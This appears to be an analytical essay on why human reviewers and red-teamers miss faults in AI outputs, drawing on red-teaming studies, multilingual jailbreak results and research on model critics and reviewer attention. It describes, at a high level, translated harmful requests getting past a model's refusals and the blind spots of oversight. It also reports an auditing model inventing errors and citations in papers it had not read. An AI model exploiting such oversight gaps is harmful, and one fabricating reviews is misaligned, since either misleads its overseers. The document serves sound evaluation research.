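The pharmacist finds slightly more faults than the patient. She appears to find almost twice as many when both are scored against a list of faults written by another pharmacist, but fewer than the patient if another patient wrote the list. Most of the patient's correct reports also look like false alarms when checked against the other pharmacist's list, because it leaves out most faults of tone.

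In the study by Popov and colleagues, the assessors may have marked some real errors that both reference linguists left out. More than half of the assessors' marks matched nothing in the linguists' reference, which would normally count against them. But the third linguist's marks matched the reference slightly less often than the assessors' did, so we can't simply dismiss the assessors' extra marks as false alarms unless we dismiss the linguist's too.

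Experts and lay reviewers also tend to work under different conditions. In the comparison by Freitag and colleagues, each German translation got three scores from a pool of six professionals but only one from a pool of 276 crowdworkers. Professionals usually earn more and may expect the client to read their work, which gives them a reason to be thorough regardless of how well they know German.

Experts are expensive, so studies usually use only a few, and one unusual person can change the result. If Russell and colleagues had happened to recruit five people like the annotator whom o1-pro fooled, they would have reported that frequent users can't recognise its articles. Researchers may also choose experts because they have done well. In that study, they recruited more frequent users because the first one had a near-perfect score.

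None of these studies gave experts and lay people the same AI outputs, collected open-ended reports from both groups, and used a list of faults written by neither group to count how many of each type each group left out. Xiao and colleagues came closest, because they created the errors themselves and compared several kinds. But their visitors rated whole sentences without having to say what was wrong, and the groups differed in only one kind of knowledge.

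The clinic could run such a study on a small scale. It would seed letters with wrong doses, missing warnings, unclear instructions and flattery, and give pharmacists and patients the same pay, instructions and time to review them. Wrong doses would be easy to score. For flattery and unclear instructions, someone would have to decide what counts as a fault, and pharmacists and patients would give different answers.

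## Blind spots in manual red-teaming

A red-teamer can miss a fault by overlooking it in an output, as any reviewer can, or by never writing a prompt that would expose it. Suppose a clinic hires her to test a system that drafts replies to patients. If none of the patients she invents is taking a second medicine, her test can't show whether the system leaves out the warning about flu powder that such patients need. If she does invent such a patient and the reply leaves out the warning, she may still not notice.

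A red-teamer may fail to notice that a reply lacks a warning it should include, but a second reader might catch this in the transcript. If she never tried the input that produces such a reply, nobody can find the fault by rereading the transcripts. Her report doesn't mention missing warnings in either case, so readers can't tell which happened.

### Inputs that nobody tried

In an early red-teaming exercise at Anthropic, crowdworkers left some effective attacks untried. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes 38,961 attempts by 324 crowdworkers in the United States to make a chat assistant say harmful things. When the researchers informally tested the models themselves, they found successful types of attack that were missing from the workers' data. The workers also never asked for harmful computer code, although the models had learned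 from some code in training. The missing attack types are stronger evidence of a blind spot because the researchers knew that those attacks worked.

About 50 of the workers made roughly 80% of the attempts, so the collection largely reflects the habits of a few people. Anthropic paid most workers per set of five conversations, which rewarded speed, and some of them reused one request with small changes. The researchers kept the instructions open to encourage creativity. They acknowledge that the instructions could have mentioned code, but they didn't know how to balance guidance with freedom.

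In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) tried much more detailed instructions at Google DeepMind. A program assembled each assignment from up to five elements: the rule the chatbot should break, how hard to push, what kind of use to imitate, a topic of the red-teamer's choice and, for hate speech and stereotypes, the group to target. With these assignments, 225 people produced 8,360 dialogues in January 2024.

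The researchers compared a sample of these dialogues with dialogues from Anthropic's collection, a public contest at the hacker conference DEF CON, and conversations in which ordinary users had flagged a chatbot's behaviour as undesirable. They sorted nearly 15,000 dialogues into 20 clusters by subject. The table gives the shares for some clusters, calculated from the researchers' counts.

| Subject | STAR | Anthropic | DEF CON | Flagged by users |
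|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racism and bias about gender or race | 42% | 6% | 3% | 4% |
| Crime and help with malicious acts | 4% | 36% | 8% | 2% |
| Passwords and personal data | 0.4% | 3% | 25% | 3% |
| Advice and recommendations | 1% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 30% |
| Image analysis and software | 0% | 0.03% | 0.3% | 13% |

The detailed instructions clearly influenced what people tried, but they don't seem to have spread the attempts more widely. The three largest clusters contain 56% of the STAR dialogues, compared with 52% of Anthropic's and 43% of DEF CON's. Weidinger and colleagues mainly claim that such instructions let an organiser choose which areas to cover, and the figures support that.

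The last column is more worrying. Ordinary users often flagged conversations about advice, the category that includes the clinic's letter, but red-teamers rarely tested it in any of the three exercises. This doesn't prove that they overlooked safety problems, since a user may flag a reply just because it is unhelpful. The STAR red-teamers also couldn't upload files, so they couldn't test some ordinary uses. But people trying to provoke a chatbot evidently ask different questions from people who want its help. NIST includes field testing in its evaluation programme to see what happens in people's regular interactions with a system.

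Some gaps come from red-teamers' starting material. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners, ten of whom had reused existing collections of harmful requests and therefore other people's categories of harm. One said that a popular collection listed more than 100 harmful actions, but that most entries reworded the same ones. Nineteen practitioners studied only single exchanges, so they could not have found faults that appear only after several turns.

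### Harms that are not on the list

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) argues that a safety benchmark fixes a set of harms in advance, and that an attacker who works within that set, whether human or machine, will not discover that it is incomplete. Gaikwad compares this with cryptography. For years academics judged systems by the security of their mathematics, until Ross Anderson surveyed cash-machine fraud in 1993 and found that almost all of it exploited faulty implementation or human procedures. Pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood, are another example. Manufacturers calibrated them mostly on light-skinned people, and a 2020 study found that they failed to show dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white ones.

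The argument is true almost by definition for benchmark scores, because a benchmark doesn't score harms it doesn't list, but it is less convincing for people. A red-teamer testing for wrong doses can still notice that the replies flatter the patient, and she can report it if the form has room, as the questionnaire in NIST's pilot did. When Ganguli and colleagues had reviewers label transcripts by topic, "Other" was a common choice, so people do come across things that a list doesn't cover.

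Gaikwad also ran a small experiment, giving the model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 75 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The model gave no unsafe replies to the English requests, but it gave 35 to the 375 requests in the other languages, or 9.3%. The rate ranged from 6.7% in Tagalog to 10.7% in Swahili and Bengali. Gaikwad left out a further 25 requests, all about copyright, because the model couldn't write fluent song lyrics in Yoruba, which made it look safer than it was.

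These results show that a test in one language can miss faults that appear in another. They don't show that a harm missing from the list escapes detection, because every harm in the experiment was on the list. Nobody had tried the same requests in those languages, and an automated script found the faults as soon as Gaikwad used it to test them there. To test the main argument, researchers would have to let native speakers look for harms of their own choosing, then check whether an automated attacker with the standard list found the same ones.

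The figures are also uncertain. A small language model classified the replies as safe or unsafe, and no speaker of the languages checked its classifications, so some of the 35 may be false alarms and it may have missed other unsafe replies. Gaikwad's statistical test treats the 375 requests as independent, although they are 75 requests repeated in five languages. That matters less, because even the five unsafe replies in Tagalog would be fairly unlikely if language made no difference.

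In GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*, an official at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) says that safeguards that look robust in English can quietly fail when users switch languages or use regional slang. One researcher whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed had asked a model in English and Chinese whether long phone use would harm their eyesight. The English reply was a sarcastic warning about going blind, while the Chinese reply was that they shouldn't worry. Someone who tested in only one of the languages, or could read only one of the replies, would have missed the fault in the other.

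### Replies that nobody recognised

Even when a red-teamer has found the right input, people often disagree about whether the attack succeeded. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers read each of 1,000 transcripts and rate the attacker's success from 0 to 4, as the attacker had already done. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.32 for the attacker and the three reviewers. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker.

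The attackers therefore agreed less with the reviewers than the reviewers did with one another. Four raters form six pairs, three of which include the attacker. Treating kappa as a simple average over the pairs, which is only roughly right, gives an agreement of about 0.43 between an attacker and a reviewer.

Kappa doesn't show whether the attacker or the reviewers were mistaken. An attacker who knows what she was after may recognise a harmful reply that others miss. She may also count a reply that isn't harmful because she wants to succeed, or dismiss a harmful one because it wasn't the harm she was looking for. The difference may also have little to do with attacking, since the reviewers all came from one freelance platform and could discuss examples in a shared chat channel, whereas most of the attackers came from another platform.

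Both attackers and reviewers can lack the knowledge to judge a reply. Some crowdworkers asked for instructions for making weapons or drugs, and the researchers didn't know whether these workers could tell a usable answer from a useless one. A practitioner interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues said that a model may answer a dangerous request with fictional instructions that pose no real risk. Some evaluators would count this as a failure because the model complied, while others would do so only if the instructions worked. A reply can also begin with a refusal and then provide what the user asked for, so a reader who stops after the first sentence will record the attack as unsuccessful.

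### How STAR judged the replies

In STAR, the red-teamer recorded after each conversation whether the chatbot had broken the assigned rule or any other rule. Two annotators then rated whether it had broken the assigned rule, on a four-point scale from "definitely" to "definitely not", and explained their ratings. If a chatbot asked to promote violence gave dangerous medical advice instead, whether that fault was recorded depended largely on the red-teamer.

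The researchers normally gave dialogues about a demographic group to annotators from that group. To test whether this mattered, they gave some of these dialogues to annotators outside the group as well or instead. Annotators from the targeted group judged that the chatbot had broken the rule in 45% of cases, compared with 39% for the others. (The article's text gives the second figure as 30%, but that doesn't fit the separate results in its tables.) The rates were 50% and 41% for hate speech, and 44% and 41% for stereotypes, where the difference could easily be due to chance.

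Weidinger and colleagues describe the annotations by group members as more sensitive. They may be right, but nobody independently established which dialogues contained a violation, so a lower reporting threshold could also explain the difference.

In their explanations, group members more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes, which outsiders may not have recognised as references to the group. Outsiders more often objected when the chatbot failed to contradict a user's offensive statement, and were more willing to pass a reply because it had a disclaimer. Each side flagged things that the other let pass, partly because they noticed different features and partly because they disagreed about what a chatbot should do.

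Red-teamers got the chatbot to break the assigned rule in 26% of attempts when they belonged to the targeted group and in 29% when they didn't, which is not a clear difference. Belonging to a group may help people recognise a harmful reply without helping them provoke one, though a difference of a few points in either direction would be hard to detect.

When two annotators' ratings were at least two points apart, a third person, the arbitrator, read the dialogue and both explanations and gave a verdict. The researchers kept all three ratings. Most arbitrators weighed both arguments instead of siding with one annotator. They often identified an unclear term in the rule, such as "promote" (can a fictional story promote a stereotype?). In other cases, annotators had disagreed about who was to blame when an attacker tricked the chatbot into a harmful reply, although the form's instructions were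 to judge only the chatbot.

Arbitration couldn't recover a fault that both annotators overlooked. It also missed some disagreements that affected the outcome, because a dialogue rated "probably broke the rule" by one annotator and "probably didn't" by the other was only one point apart and never reached an arbitrator. Overall agreement by Krippendorff's alpha, which has a similar scale to kappa, was 0.50 for the full ratings and 0.47 for a simple yes or no.

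### How researchers choose human judges

STAR took unusual care in choosing who judged the replies. Only eight of the 22 practitioners interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues used human judges, and most of the practitioners described no criteria for choosing them. Some relied on students or colleagues. One described his judges as well educated, with graduate degrees and good English. Another hired anonymous crowdworkers to check an automatic classifier and was the only one to mention a serious drawback, that such workers may be careless to earn money faster.

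None of the 22 had worked with experts from outside computer science on red-teaming, although one said that judging instructions for making poison gas takes a professional. Another didn't know whether to count replies about smoking cannabis as harmful because the law differed between his home country and the one he worked in. A colleague from a third country might have judged those replies differently without noticing that there was any doubt about them.

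The practitioners also followed different procedures. Some read a sample of replies to get a sense of the model's behaviour, some used a three-level scale from earlier papers, and one used an automated check, then a set of rules, then human review. They had no agreed standards for selecting judges or designing the evaluation. If two teams report different success rates, the cause may be a difference in the models or in the judges. Fifteen of the 22 practitioners were doctoral students and only three came from industry, so the study provides little evidence about the practices of large AI companies.

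### Testers' reports beside annotators' reports

Comparing a red-teamer's own report with other people's annotations of the same dialogue could show which faults she encountered but didn't record. NIST collected both in its autumn 2024 pilot, which was part of its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. According to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, 457 people enrolled in the red-teaming, which the nonprofit Humane Intelligence helped to organise. Any adult living in the United States could take part.

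The red-teamers tried to make applications reveal television plots, suggest food a user had ruled out, or invent travel information. Afterwards they reported how many attacks they had tried, how many had succeeded, and how often the application had obviously broken its rules. NIST converted these answers and the annotators' judgements into scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk.

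| Scenario | Annotators' score for broken rules | Red-teamers' score for successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 3.87 | 1.98 |
| Television | 5.40 | 3.13 |
| Meals | 4.24 | 1.89 |

These scores don't establish that the red-teamers overlooked many of their own successes. The scores are averages that don't pair each red-teamer's answers with the annotations of her dialogue, and the two groups answered different questions. If a red-teamer makes five attacks in one conversation and one succeeds, she reports a success rate of 20%, while the annotator records only that the application broke its rules. Their scores differ even though they agree about what happened.

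Omissions could also cause a real difference. Under NIST's definition, an application breaks its rules if it either reveals prohibited information or withholds permitted information. This was in the instructions, but a red-teamer seeking a spoiler might still have counted an unhelpful refusal as a failed attack.

The annotators couldn't always tell either. In the larger of two sets of judgements from the pilot, they answered "yes" 185 times, "no" 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times. NIST then averaged the annotators' and red-teamers' results into one red-teaming score for each application, which hides any disagreement between the two groups. The pilot results also don't yet account for measurement uncertainty, according to *Branching Out* (2025), a paper on the scoring method.

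NIST could learn more from the same data, because each session has one tester and one dialogue. The most interesting sessions would be those where the annotators found a violation but the red-teamer reported no successful attack. Someone would have to reread these sessions, since the annotators may have raised false alarms.

Humane Intelligence invited 30 of the highest-scoring participants in the pilot to a second exercise at CAMLIS, a cybersecurity conference, where they tested office software. They also assessed the six risk categories they had to use, which gave them a chance to point out harms that the list omitted. However, they had earned their high scores by making an application break known rules, and someone who is good at that may not be good at noticing faults that no rule covers.

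Singapore's challenge also involved both red-teamers and annotators (IMDA, 2025). More than 350 people from nine countries tested four models for stereotypes in late 2024, according to Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025). IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* reports that experts at the opening event produced over 1,000 successful prompts. That total doesn't show how many stereotyped replies the experts received but didn't object to. Counting those would require annotating the supposedly unsuccessful conversations too.

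The annotators in such a comparison also shouldn't know what the first judge decided. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes joint tests of AI agents by several countries' safety institutes. Because of feedback on an earlier round, the organisers kept a language model's verdicts off the annotators' main sheet to avoid influencing them.

### Whether automated red-teaming finds more

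Gaikwad cites recent studies in which automated attackers found more vulnerabilities on standard benchmarks than people did, and at lower cost. Gaikwad accepts this result for a fixed list of harms. The result is plausible because a program can try thousands of variations without getting tired, but a count of successful attacks doesn't show how many different faults they revealed.

In a large public contest, participants tried to make 22 models produce 44 harmful behaviours that the organisers had specified. Gray Swan (2025), the company that ran the contest with the UK's AI Security Institute, reports 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, an average of 64 successes for each behaviour in each model. Repeated successes help to show how easily a model fails, but they can't include any kind of harm that the organisers left out.

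A count of successes also depends on who or what judges the replies. One practitioner told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that a competition had produced more than two million interactions, far too many to hire people to read. Another found that an automatic judge could score the same prompt differently on different occasions. If such a judge wrongly counted 1% of failed attempts as successes in an exercise the size of Gray Swan's, it would add about 17,000 to the total. The judge could also overlook the same kind of harmful reply every time, and more attempts would not reveal the mistake.

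Suppose an automated attacker makes the clinic's system give a wrong dose in 500 conversations, while a human team reports 20 wrong doses, three missing warnings and one reply that flatters a patient into staying at home. If every success counts equally, the automated attacker scores higher, 500 to 24, but the human team found more kinds of fault. In another test, the automated attacker could find more kinds, because it might try combinations of medicines that nobody on the team had thought of.

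Gaikwad proposes separate measures for how efficiently a method searches a fixed list of harms and how quickly it finds harms not on the list. The second measure needs a rule for what counts as new. Without one, a team could improve its score by reporting flattery about medical decisions, diet and exercise as three separate discoveries.

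## Which remedies reduce misses, and what new misses they cause

The clinic can catch more faults by having more people read each letter, giving reviewers a critique written by a model, letting a model do the reviewing, or changing the form. Most of these remedies work at only one or two of the stages between an output and a report, and most also add false alarms or lead reviewers to miss other faults.

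### More readers

If a reviewer finds a fault with probability p, she misses it with probability 1 − p. When k reviewers read independently, all of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^k. The share of faults that at least one of them finds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each reviewer finds 30% of the faults and all faults are equally easy to find, three reviewers should find 66% and five should find 83%. Extra reviewers help much less if half of the faults require knowledge nobody on the staff has, even if each reviewer still finds 30% overall by catching 60% of the ordinary faults.

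| Reviewers | All faults equally hard | Half the faults beyond everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 47% |
| 5 | 83% | 49% |
| 10 | 97% | 50% |

Real cases are less extreme, but whenever the same faults are hard for everyone, the true figure is lower than the formula's, because additional readers mostly find the easy faults again. (Capture-recapture estimates go wrong for the same reason.)

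Readers with different blind spots should together find more faults than readers with the same ones. In the invented example, the pharmacist reports 9 of 12 medical faults and 2 of 8 faults of tone or clarity, while the patient reports 3 and 6. Two such pharmacists would find about 15 of the 20 faults between them, and a pharmacist and a patient would find about 16. The gain is small, and the mixed pair would find fewer of the medical faults (about 10 instead of 11), which might matter more to the clinic than the others.

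False alarms add up in the same way. If each reader wrongly reports 10% of the letters that have no faults, five independent readers will together report 41% of them, and someone has to check each report.

Whether the readers work together may also matter. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes research in which two people searched the same mammogram. Pairs in the same room became better at telling cancers from healthy tissue. Pairs in separate rooms also found more cancers, but mainly because a second reader offset people's reluctance to report something rare.

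A second reader can catch a fault that the first one skipped, overlooked, misjudged or forgot to record. But if the review form has no place for tone, adding readers won't help, because all of them will leave flattery out of their reports.

### Revising someone else's marks

A second reader can also start from the first reader's findings. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) had professional translators mark errors in machine translations of news and then revise a set of existing marks. Those marks came from the same translator, another translator or a model, and the researchers didn't tell the translators which. The table gives deletions and additions as a share of the existing marks.

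| Marks under revision | Deleted, Chinese–English | Added, Chinese–English | Deleted, English–German | Added, English–German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translator's own | 11% | 30% | 10% | 41% |
| Another translator's | 25% | 59% | 21% | 55% |
| A model's | 29% | 174% | 25% | 202% |

People who reread their own work added half to three quarters as many marks as people who revised a colleague's work. A good part of what a second person contributes may therefore come from reading the work again, which the first person could do herself.

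Some of the additions could be false alarms. Riley and colleagues checked this indirectly by comparing people who had worked on separate sets of marks. After revision, their agreement on how to rank pairs of translations rose from about 53% to 57% for Chinese–English and from about 57% to 65% for English–German. This suggests many of the additions were real errors, although two groups of translators can also share a mistaken habit.

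Revisers also leave some false marks in place. The researchers took random one- or two-word passages that no translator had marked and labelled them as major errors. Revisers kept 13% of these labels in one language pair and 25% in the other. Most revisers deleted nearly all of them, but one kept 79%. A clinic that relies on a second reader to remove false alarms should therefore test each reader individually.

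Starting from a model's marks saved only 12% of the time for one language pair and 2% for the other. The translators had originally marked 2.7 times as many errors as the models, so after deleting and adding marks, those who started from a model's marks ended up with roughly as many as people who started from scratch. Their marks still agreed slightly better with the revised human marks.

### Critiques written by a model

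A critique points to a passage and gives reasons, so it can help a reviewer who has noticed something but can't judge it. OpenAI tested this with models based on GPT-4. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT to find errors in code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code, and other contractors reviewed it. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece.

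CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique caught about as many as CriticGPT alone. They reported fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT alone, but more than contractors working without help. In this experiment, people helped the model mainly by removing false alarms rather than by finding more bugs.

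McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' poor results mostly to their short reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs. The bugs were hard for the models too, since the people inserting them had to check that a model critic missed each one at least once in three attempts. Natural bugs that people had already caught were easier and less severe, so the size of the models' advantage may not carry over to ordinary reviewing.

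Critiques that made more claims caught more real bugs but also contained more invented ones. The researchers could adjust this balance by changing the length of a critique, much like adjusting a reporting threshold, but they didn't know which balance was best.

CriticGPT was also run on replies in ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it flagged a problem, a second person read the reply with the critique, and in 24% of these cases the problem substantially lowered the rating. When second raters judged "flawless" replies without a critique, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The 24% applies only to replies that CriticGPT had criticised, while the 6% comes from a separate check without that selection, so the two figures don't show that critiques quadruple the number of faults found. The second raters may also have accepted some criticisms because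 they sounded convincing, which is also a risk with re-adjudicated labels.

More recent work confirms that models can find mistakes that human checkers missed. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) used GPT-4.1 mini to re-examine 100 labels that people had given to scientific papers and that had passed a human quality check. Of these, 26 were wrong, often because someone had overlooked a small detail. To judge whether such a check is worthwhile, we would also need to know how often the model disputes a correct label.

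### What reviewers do with unflagged passages

When CriticGPT wrote the first draft of a critique, contractors often kept or deleted its comments but less often added their own. They may have had little left to add, or they may have stopped looking for other problems. The second possibility has precedents in aviation and monitoring work, where people overlook problems that an automated system fails to flag, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

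Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, provide the best evidence that reviewers keep looking for errors beyond those a model has marked. They gave professional translators texts in which a model had marked likely errors. Some texts contained a planted error that the model had not marked. Translators with the model's marks flagged 71% of these planted errors, while translators without the marks flagged 56%.

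This result is encouraging, but the planted errors were glaring. In one, a sentence about postponing a meeting broke off into "squirrels are never". The annotators with help also ended up with more than three times as many marks per passage overall, so they may have become readier to mark things. They did worse on another measure, scoring the damaged version lower than the original in 76% of cases, compared with 86% for annotators without help.

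*QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) found signs of neglect in one group of translators but not in another. Professionals corrected machine translations from English into Dutch or Italian. Some saw possible errors highlighted, based on one of two automatic methods or on other translators' corrections, and the rest saw no highlights. The researchers then checked how much of the same passages the translators without highlights had changed. The shares of text edited are given below, with a range for the three sources of highlights.

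| | Highlights hidden | Highlights visible |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch, highlighted passages | 22–28% | 20–26% |
| Dutch, everything else | 11–12% | 6–8% |
| Italian, highlighted passages | 11–18% | 25–37% |
| Italian, everything else | 3–4% | 8–14% |

The Dutch translators edited the highlighted passages about as much as they would have without the highlights, but edited the rest much less. The Italian translators edited more everywhere. Sarti and colleagues suggest that culture may play a part, but each condition had only three translators per language, so a few people's habits could explain the whole pattern. Less editing also doesn't necessarily mean more misses, because translators often change wording that was already acceptable.

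The researchers had planted 13critical errors, such as reversed numbers and negated statements. Translators with highlights corrected 16–20% more of them than those without. Most of the planted errors were highlighted, so this result doesn't show whether people neglect unflagged text. Most translators said the highlights hadn't influenced their edits or helped them find errors, so the clinic shouldn't rely on asking reviewers whether such help works.

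Similar behaviour appears in image labelling. In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026), people corrected boxes that a model had drawn on images. Those who could see where the model was uncertain edited the other boxes less often than people who couldn't. This is a sensible way to divide attention only if the model's uncertainty is a reliable guide to its errors, because otherwise people can miss errors in the boxes where the model seemed certain.

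The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct a model's wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that people who viewed AI favourably left more errors uncorrected, while those who viewed it unfavourably changed more suggestions that were right. Whether the first suggestions were accurate made little difference to how participants treated later ones. A warning or a bad first experience may therefore not be enough to keep reviewers alert.

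The clinic could test for neglect by planting some wrong doses in passages that its model flags and others in passages that it doesn't. If reviewers who see the flags catch fewer of the errors in unflagged passages than reviewers who don't see the flags, the flags are causing new misses.

### Models that review on their own

A model doesn't tire over a long series of reviews, but the wording of its task can limit what it reports. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) gave four models 64 radiology descriptions assembled from templates, each mentioning a lung nodule and an unrelated dangerous finding, such as a collapsed lung. When asked to report everything important, the models mentioned the dangerous finding almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the dangerous finding in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet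 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. The narrower request cut reporting by as much as 92 percentage points. When told to report only the nodule, none of the models mentioned the dangerous finding.

Newer or larger models were not always better. On 24 of the descriptions, GPT-5 never mentioned the danger in response to a narrow request, although many of its replies were empty and weren't counted. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned it at most 9% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it 83% to 96% of the time.

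Shin compares this with the gorilla experiments, but the models' omissions seem to occur at the recording stage. The models could report the finding when the request allowed it, but left it out when the request was about something else. The practical risk for the clinic is the same, because a model asked to check only doses may not mention a missing warning, even if it would have done so in answer to a broader question.

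Shin then gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 24 of the descriptions along with GPT-4o mini's narrow reports, all of which omitted the second danger, and asked it to flag any missing critical finding. It flagged the omitted danger in all 24 cases. On 24 similar descriptions without a second danger, it raised three false alerts (a rate of 0.12), but none contained a made-up acute finding.

The descriptions stated each danger in words, and the models had already reported almost all of them when asked an open question. The result therefore supports asking a broad question, but it doesn't show that asking a second model is better than putting that question to the first. Shin, the paper's only author, used synthetic cases and had two language models judge whether each reply mentioned the danger, with only spot checks of his own. Both judges were also among the models he tested, though excluding their judgments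 of their own replies changed none of the main results. Even 24 successes out of 24 are compatible with a true miss rate above 10%.

The false alerts could matter more in practice. If 10 in 1,000 letters contain a dangerous omission, a critic with Shin's false-alert rate would raise about 120 false alerts and at most 10 true ones. Staff who have to dismiss twelve false alerts for every true one may start dismissing the true ones too.

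Models that work alone look worse when tested with planted errors. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted three errors in each of 150 academic papers: a typing error, a reversed claim and an absurd phrase such as "dolphin choir". They asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find the errors in 60 of these papers.

| Test | Papers | Planted errors found |
|---|---|---|
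| One paper at a time | 2 | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| Small batches | 10 | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Large batches | 48 | 4 of 144 (2.8%) |

In the large batches, the model reported absurd phrases that appeared in none of the papers, including "telepathic squirrel". It gave page numbers and reasons for them, with no indication that it had failed to process the documents.

Parekh and colleagues attribute the collapse to the workload, but the "large" batches contained only eight papers each. The model found 15 of the 21 planted errors in a "small" batch of seven, so one extra paper is unlikely to have made such a difference. The model had to fetch the papers from web addresses and may have failed to open them, or the six batches together may have overloaded it. The researchers ran each test only once, and they acknowledge that they can't tell whether overload or failed retrieval caused the collapse. The safest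 conclusion is that a model can produce a convincing review of documents it hasn't properly read.

They recommend automatically checking that every passage the model quotes appears in the document. This would have caught the squirrel error, but it wouldn't catch a false complaint about a real sentence. It also can't confirm that a warning is missing, because there is no passage to look up.

A reported error may be real even if it wasn't planted. Parekh and colleagues cite a study by Lovering and others (2025) in which experts inserted inconsistencies into long technical documents. The strongest model found 64% of them, and reviewers found that most of the unplanted errors reported by models were real.

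A model's explanation can also describe a fault that its score doesn't reflect. In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) damaged answers in ways that should have lowered their scores. On average, five models then commonly used as evaluators missed the drop in quality in more than half of the cases. Sometimes a model correctly described the error in its explanation but gave the same score as before. These models are now old, but the problem is easy to check for. If the clinic uses a model to score letters, it should read the explanations for some high scores as well as the low ones.

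### Open report first, checklist second

To keep a checklist from narrowing what a reviewer looks for, the clinic could ask for an open report first and show her the checklist only after she submits it. No published study seems to have tested this order on AI outputs.

The closest evidence comes from mammograms. In an experiment described in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, 20 people without medical training each searched about 2,000 images, a tenth of which contained a cancer. In half of the trials, red boxes marking suspicious areas appeared with the image. In the other half, the boxes appeared only after the person had answered, and the person could then change the answer.

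People missed 21% of the cancers when they searched first and 29% when they saw the boxes from the start, with no clear difference in false alarms. But when the box was in the right place, those who searched first missed 11%, compared with 6% for those who saw the boxes from the start. They typically spent only about half a second on the second look, so they may have tended to keep their first answer. A reviewer who has just written that a letter is fine might treat a checklist the same way.

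The overall gain is also less certain than it looks from the percentages, because it came from trials in which the box marked the wrong place and participants only had to say whether there was a cancer, not where. Someone who changed her answer to "yes" because of a misplaced box counted as having found the cancer. This is like flagging a correct sentence in a clinic letter when the actual error is a wrong dose elsewhere in the letter.

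A reviewer who knows that help is coming may search less carefully at first. The same article cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues, in which people covered less of an image when they expected prompts afterwards than when they didn't. Making the second step optional isn't a good solution either. When participants in another experiment could choose whether to see the boxes, they did so in only 34% of trials. They missed 32% of cancers, compared with 26% when the boxes appeared automatically, although they also raised fewer false alarms (17% compared with 30%).

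The clinic could test the order on letters by comparing three groups of reviewers. The first would write only an open report, the second would use only a checklist, and the third would write the report and then use the checklist. The letters would need seeded faults, some on the checklist and some not. If the third group reported more of the listed faults than the first and more of the unlisted faults than the second, the extra minutes might be worth it.

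### Continuous checks on the reviewers

Seeded errors can show whether any of these changes helped. Researchers already use them on AI outputs. Zouhar and colleagues planted 12 in every 100 passages, and Schmidtová and colleagues used them in attention checks, but each did so within a single study. A permanent check could follow the example of Evans and colleagues, who slipped known cases into radiologists' ordinary work at a hospital over nine months.

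Reviewers miss more faults when faults are rare, so the seeded faults have to be rare too, which makes measuring a miss rate slow. To estimate a miss rate of 30% to within about 10 percentage points, the clinic needs roughly 80 seeded letters per reviewer. At one seed in 100 letters, each reviewer would have to check 8,000 letters. The clinic could pool the results of several reviewers, but then it wouldn't know which of them were missing the faults. It would also have to make sure that no seeded overdose reached a patient.

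Planted errors can change reviewers' behaviour as well as measure it. Zouhar and colleagues found that annotators accepted 84% of the model's marks just before a planted error that the model had missed, and 73% just after it. If the clinic's model is usually right, this extra suspicion may lead reviewers to reject some correct reports. The clinic can also plant false complaints, as Riley and colleagues did, to see whether reviewers delete them or pass them on.

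Seeds can't show whether reviewers noticed a feature they didn't report. To find out, the clinic could add forced-choice probes on a small sample of reports, though these too are only a proposal for AI outputs. If many reviewers who didn't report the praise remember it, the clinic should change its form or instructions before paying for more readers.
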